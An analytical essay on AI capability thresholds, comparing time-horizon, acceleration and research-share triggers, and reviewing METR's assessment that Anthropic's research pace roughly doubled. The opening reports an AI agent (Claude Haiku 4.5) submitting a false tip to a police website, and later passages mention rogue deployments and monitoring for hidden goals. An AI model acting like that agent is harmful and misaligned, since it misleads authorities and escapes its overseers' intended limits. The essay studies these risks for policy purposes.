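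In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The persistence that makes an agent good at long tasks probably contributed to these incidents, as one would expect from Soares's argument. But Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and submitting a web form takes a person only a few minutes, so a high horizon threshold could easily have missed the model. Anthropic responded by removing the access that had made the actions possible, a measure unrelated to horizon.

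#### Usefulness and danger side by side

| Level and date | Evidence of usefulness | Signs of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, April 2025 | AI tools slowed experienced developers in METR's trial | Anthropic could not rule out help with chemical and biological weapons a month later |
| 2 hours, August 2025 | The best agent automated 2.5% of freelance projects two months later | METR judged GPT-5 and its successor low-risk for its two main dangers |
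| 8 hours, February 2026 | Agents did significant engineering work inside AI companies | Small rogue deployments were plausible |
| Perhaps 20 hours, May 2026 | The best agent automated 41.3% of freelance projects by November | OpenAI placed Astra above its Critical cyber threshold by September |

The table is evidence against the claim that a horizon threshold only detects useful agents. Models crossed the one-hour and two-hour levels before most of the usefulness and most of the danger appeared. By the time a model crossed eight hours, agents were doing valuable work and showing signs of danger, which is roughly what people who consider generality hazardous would expect.

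### False alarms or early warnings

The early levels were arguably false alarms. The models that first crossed the one- and two-hour horizons caused no catastrophe, METR cleared GPT-5 and its successor of the dangers it assessed, and Anthropic decided that 2–8 hour tasks did not justify strong safeguards. A developer that had stopped training at the one-hour horizon would have given up a lot of useful AI, including most of its improvement in freelance work since then. The exception was possible help with weapons, which a targeted threshold detected without a horizon measurement.

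But a warning can be useful even if the model that sets it off is harmless, as long as it comes early enough for people to prepare. If horizons double every *T* months, the time between an early level *h*₁ and a later level *h*₂ is

$$\text{warning} = T \log_2 \frac{h_2}{h_1}$$

Between o3 and Opus 4.6, measured horizons grew about sixfold in ten months, or one doubling roughly every four months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates a slightly faster pace, with a slower rate before 2024. The warning before models reached 20 hours would have been:

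| Level that sets off the warning | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 months | 17 months |
| 2 hours | 23 months | 13 months |
| 8 hours | 9 months | 5 months |

o3 passed one hour ten months before METR began its study of rogue deployments, and 16 months before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. That is useful notice for a company that needs to hire security staff and write new tests. Models passed eight hours only six months before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic estimated in its 2023 policy that protecting its most dangerous future models from states would probably take several years of planning. If so, even the one-hour threshold came too late.

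Both readings can be right if they concern different responses to crossing the threshold. Reaching the one-hour horizon was a poor reason to stop training a model, but it was a reasonable time to start strengthening security. Anthropic's checkpoint fits this view better than its 2023 trigger does. However, the checkpoint needed a firm deadline for the security work, and Anthropic promised only to aim for one.

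A better objection to the early-warning reading is that almost everything about AI was increasing at the time, so nearly any alarm set in 2025 would have come before the dangers of 2026. A company could have chosen a mathematics score, a level of training compute or the date April 2025, and claimed the same 16 months of warning. The timing shows that a horizon threshold could have been useful, but not that it would have been more useful than a fixed date. To show that, researchers would need to compare models released at about the same time and find that those with longer horizons were more dangerous.

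#### Why the absence of catastrophe doesn't settle it

No AI catastrophe followed any of these crossings. This is consistent with the early levels being either false alarms or warnings about later models, since the models that first crossed them would be harmless in both cases.

The record is also far too short to distinguish a small risk from a negligible one. Suppose one person thinks models past the one-hour level carry a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 0.01%. The probability of no catastrophe between April 2025 and December 2026 is 96.7% on the first view and 99.98% on the second. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 50.8%. If the risks stayed constant, raising that to 90% would take about 109 years without a catastrophe. Yet a 2% yearly chance is far more than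 the 0.1% risk that METR's protocol was meant to detect.

Successful safeguards could also explain the lack of recorded harm. From May 2025, Anthropic had safeguards to stop its models from helping with weapons, and OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions.

Tests of what models can do without safeguards are more informative, because nobody has to wait for a disaster. If evaluators had tested o3 and Opus 4.6 with their safeguards off, on the same hazards and with the same access, they could have seen how much danger increased between a two-hour horizon and a 12-hour one. Smaller incidents are also evidence, as long as developers report them promptly and record which model was involved and what it had access to. The false tip in Philadelphia did little damage, but it is better evidence of how agents behave when they meet a restriction than 20 months without a catastrophe.

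## AI research automation as both product and hazard

Usefulness and danger are hardest to tell apart when an AI system does AI research. Developers want systems that write training code, run experiments and find better algorithms, because a company that improves its models faster can sell better ones sooner. But dangerous abilities could also arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone had built safeguards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor, might bring "enormous good" in science and healthcare but might also make people more likely to lose control of AI.

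Suppose a company expects that in 24 months it will have a model that can design new pathogens, and it needs 18 months to build safeguards for that model. If AI doubles the speed of capability research but doesn't speed up safety research, the model arrives after 12 months, six months before the safeguards. If AI also makes safety research 50% faster, both are ready after 12 months. The danger depends on the difference between the two speeds, so measuring only how fast capabilities are improving would miss part of it.

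A good test can at least partly distinguish most dangerous abilities from similar useful ones, but this doesn't work for automated AI research, because the same experiment may make a model better at both accounting and hacking, and the developer wants the result either way. Restricting access doesn't help much either. OpenAI could reserve Astra's advanced cyber functions for vetted defenders, but an automated AI researcher is most useful to the developer's own staff.

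AI companies already get a lot out of automating AI research. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

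### Two companies' thresholds

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's July 2026 policy has two routes to its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of overall progress, so that one year brings as much progress "as one would see in two years at baseline".

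The doubling must be relative to both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can apply before Anthropic has measured all this.

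OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company has been rewriting since August 2026, describes self-improvement partly by how much a model helps researchers:

| | What a model or company must reach | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | A model that could do the work of all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost | Its human staff |
| Anthropic, pace | Twice the rate of overall progress, plausibly thanks in large part to AI | The fastest extended progress without much AI help |
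| OpenAI, High | Help equal to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 |

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern is more junior than the mid-career engineer used to define the High level in OpenAI's safety framework, so meeting the goal does not show that its models are above that level. But an automated AI researcher would be close to the framework's Critical level. OpenAI's research goals therefore include abilities similar to those its safety framework treats as dangers.

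### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff.

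In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had less confidence in this judgment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

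Reporting a figure of 1.97 to the public as "less than two" is accurate but not very informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

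In a filing to the American securities regulator on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In a filing on 2 November, it added that it had already failed to notice one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its own estimate three days later.

#### METR's estimate

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

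The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
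| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The overall judgment also relied on evidence METR could not publish, and not everyone on METR's team agreed.

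METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If contributions simply add up, AI supplied 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in a pace now 1.9 times its old level, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times that level. That is less than a doubling, but under Anthropic's policy AI needs to account for only a substantial part of the doubling.

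METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

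Anthropic's reason for the redactions is self-interested but has some merit. A detailed explanation of how AI doubled a company's pace would help anyone who wanted to do the same. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing evidence of the danger could also increase it.

#### Cotra's reading

The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra argues that the pace of progress has roughly doubled and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued, which together meet the policy's definition.

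The measured acceleration depends heavily on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the 19 months before October 2025, which it noted may have been a slow stretch for Anthropic. If the company's fastest earlier period was 20% quicker than those 19 months, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to 1.6 against the policy's baseline. But if AI was already speeding up research during those months, METR's comparison would understate its effect.

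Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes partly from using more computing power in training and partly from better algorithms. Let *c* be the contribution of computing power and *s* the contribution of better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, then to multiply total progress by *A*, researchers must multiply the algorithmic part by

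$$M = A + (A-1)\frac{c}{s}$$

Cotra estimates that a doubling requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which fits if *c* is between half of *s* and all of it. But finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research labour has to rise by a factor of *M*². Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra puts this increase at four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the increase needed today might be about tenfold.

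The same arithmetic can be used to compare OpenAI's thresholds with Anthropic's. If giving each researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant doubles the researcher's labour, algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress rises by only 20–30%. OpenAI would then reach its High level well before it met Anthropic's definition of a doubling. Producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time would require algorithms to improve seven to nine times as fast, which would take 49 to 81 times the labour. These figures depend on all the simplifications in Cotra's model, but they show how much the two companies' definitions differ.

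In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, close to Cotra's figure of ten. METR rightly treats the polls as very loose evidence, since the developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a median speed-up of three times but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

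#### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A one-time doubling in the pace of AI progress is less frightening than a pace that keeps increasing. The pace could keep increasing through a loop in which better models do more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and that research produces better models. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure.

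Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first step, since a moderate improvement in models led to a large increase in useful labour. The second step is more doubtful, because a company with a thousand automated researchers still has to wait for computers to run their experiments. Progress doubled without hitting that limit, which counts against economists who expected it to matter immediately, but it could still matter later. Davidson therefore now expects full automation sooner but considers runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

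This matters for the threshold because the policy requires that the trend seem likely to produce greater acceleration. But Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway loop, and that people are not prepared for that either.

#### The determination

In safety documentation published on 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the first is about one model, while the second is based on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

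Relying on expectations makes sense when the evidence arrives late. If research doubled in speed six months ago, progress over the past year would average only 1.5 times the old rate, and a company that required a full year of doubled progress would have to wait another six months. But the filing doesn't identify the future models or disclose how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when, so outsiders know that the company has reached its threshold but can't check the forecast behind it.

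### Whether the crossing slowed Anthropic down

There is little sign that it did. Anthropic says in the filing that it is "evaluating the implications" and will report further. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether models have hidden goals, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug bounty participants do. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

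凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 2 November filing, says Anthropic was also considering a policy change to ensure that people always direct the development of its frontier models. It adds that the company did not intend to let Claude design them entirely by itself without effective oversight. The change would limit how far automation can go, but it wouldn't necessarily slow automation before it reached that limit.

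Anthropic released its new models the day before it filed the determination. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million of the company's own shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before costs. The shares had gone on sale by 20 November, in what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster offering.

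Anthropic says that a halt by one company would only change who leads. According to Tom's Hardware, it has said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that appeal alongside METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace.

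The explanation is reasonable for a company that is level with its competitors but weaker for one that is ahead, because a company with a three-month lead could use that time to work on safeguards without falling behind. Anthropic accepts this in principle, since its policy commits it to delaying development in some circumstances when it has a clear lead.

The threshold made Anthropic disclose more than it otherwise might have. Anthropic had to tell investors about the acceleration in terms that outsiders could compare with a published definition, and Cotra could then argue that it had understated its position. METR's access is harder to attribute to the crossing, because its staff arrived three months before Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold. Overall, the threshold seems to have worked as a warning, but crossing it had very few consequences.

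### What METR's capability update adds

On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published METR's tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At that pace, models would take about seven months to go from week-long tasks to the month-long tasks that Kwa and colleagues set out to forecast.

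The models did much worse where success is a matter of judgment. They failed to design any evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the gap to reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Developers can't easily reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether it was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same report, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

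OpenAI's data show a similar gap between performance on tests and in research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* covers research tasks that OpenAI staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimated that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

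An agent with a 40-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples should succeed on about 90% of three-hour tasks. A 46% success rate on those tasks corresponds to a horizon of two to three hours. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's tasks and time estimates differ from METR's. Staff also probably give agents work they think agents can do, in which case 46% would overstate the success rate on research tasks overall. But the comparison suggests that an agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks may have a horizon less than a tenth as long on a company's actual research.

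The need for judgment may therefore protect against full automation for now. METR also reported from inside Anthropic that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". However, people can supply the judgment while AI does the rest. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. If implementation caused most of the old delay, research can speed up a great deal before models have good research taste.

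### Horizon, acceleration or share of the work

A threshold for the danger of automated AI research could be based on the length of tasks models can do, how fast their abilities are improving, or the share of AI research they do.

An outside evaluator can measure task horizon on one model without seeing a company's secrets. But it measures performance on checkable tasks, not what a company does with the model. METR's update also covers only public models, while developers use stronger ones internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A horizon trigger would therefore have to apply when a developer's staff start using a model, rather than when customers do.

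Acceleration of AI progress is the measure closest to what people fear, since it determines how much time remains to build safeguards. But it can only be measured late, is hard to attribute to AI, and is sensitive to the choice of baseline, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate of acceleration, like time horizons, is based on well-specified tasks, so a long horizon and a rapid rise in benchmark scores are not independent evidence that AI can take over research.

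The share of research that AI does should rise before the results show up in new models. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. This trend would have attracted attention before anyone could establish a doubling. But Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and a share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI does a fraction *f* of a job instantly and people must do the rest as slowly as before, the greatest possible speed-up is

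$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If AI eliminated 26% of the time a job used to take, the job would go 1.35 times faster. To make it 12 times faster, AI would have to eliminate about 92% of that time. Both figures could be right, because people may lead most projects while delegating nearly all the labour in them, but a threshold would need to specify whether it meant the share of projects AI leads or the share of labour it does.

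Kwa (2026) estimates researchers' productivity from lines of code, which are easy to count. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' productivity. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which could easily stop being true without the company noticing.

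The share of research led by AI is probably the best early trigger, if outsiders can audit a sample of projects and agree on what "led" means. It is also the only one of these measures that shows whether people are still making the decisions. A company could then use measured acceleration to confirm the warning and decide how urgently to respond. Waiting for proof of a doubling would leave very little time to act.

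### The incentive to reinterpret the threshold

A company that succeeds commercially at automating research will cross any threshold on automated research, so it has a reason to raise the threshold. Anthropic has revised its own thresholds in ways that look suspicious in hindsight. In March 2025, the lower of its two research thresholds was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. By July 2026, the nearest equivalent was the much harder task of replacing every researcher and engineer. The February 2026 rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic said it was getting difficult to rule out that a model had reached the old threshold. That version measured a doubling in the pace of progress against the 2018–2024 average. The July version instead requires twice the fastest extended pace, which is a higher threshold if that pace was faster than the 2018–2024 average.

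In April, Anthropic also said that the doubling meant overall progress, not researchers' productivity. If it had meant productivity, Kwa's estimate would have put the company over the threshold by the middle of the year. Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, but by Cotra's calculation, AI must supply about five times as much labour to double overall progress as to double productivity.

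The April change has a good defence. Safeguards have to keep up with what models can do, and researchers who feel more productive may not be producing better models. Productivity is also very hard to measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a claimed fourfold gain very unlikely if it means that AI helps as much as staff working at four times their normal speed on everything. Anthropic also did not use every ambiguity to avoid crossing the threshold. In November it could have waited for more data, but it instead used the word "expect" to declare the threshold met.

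The declaration had little downside for Anthropic, though. The policy did not require it to stop, and a company selling shares benefits from telling investors that AI is about to double its rate of progress. It also has a legal reason to disclose risks before the sale. A company has a strong incentive to deny crossing a threshold only when crossing it has serious consequences for the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI would have far more reason than Anthropic to dispute whether it had reached the threshold.

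This makes thresholds hard to design, because a response severe enough to matter also gives the developer a reason to deny crossing the threshold, while a mild one encourages honest reports that change little. It would help to fix the baseline in advance and to let an outside body decide when a company has crossed, though that body would need to see the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena this evidence from Anthropic, which would let officials examine the forecasts without showing competitors how to speed up their own work.
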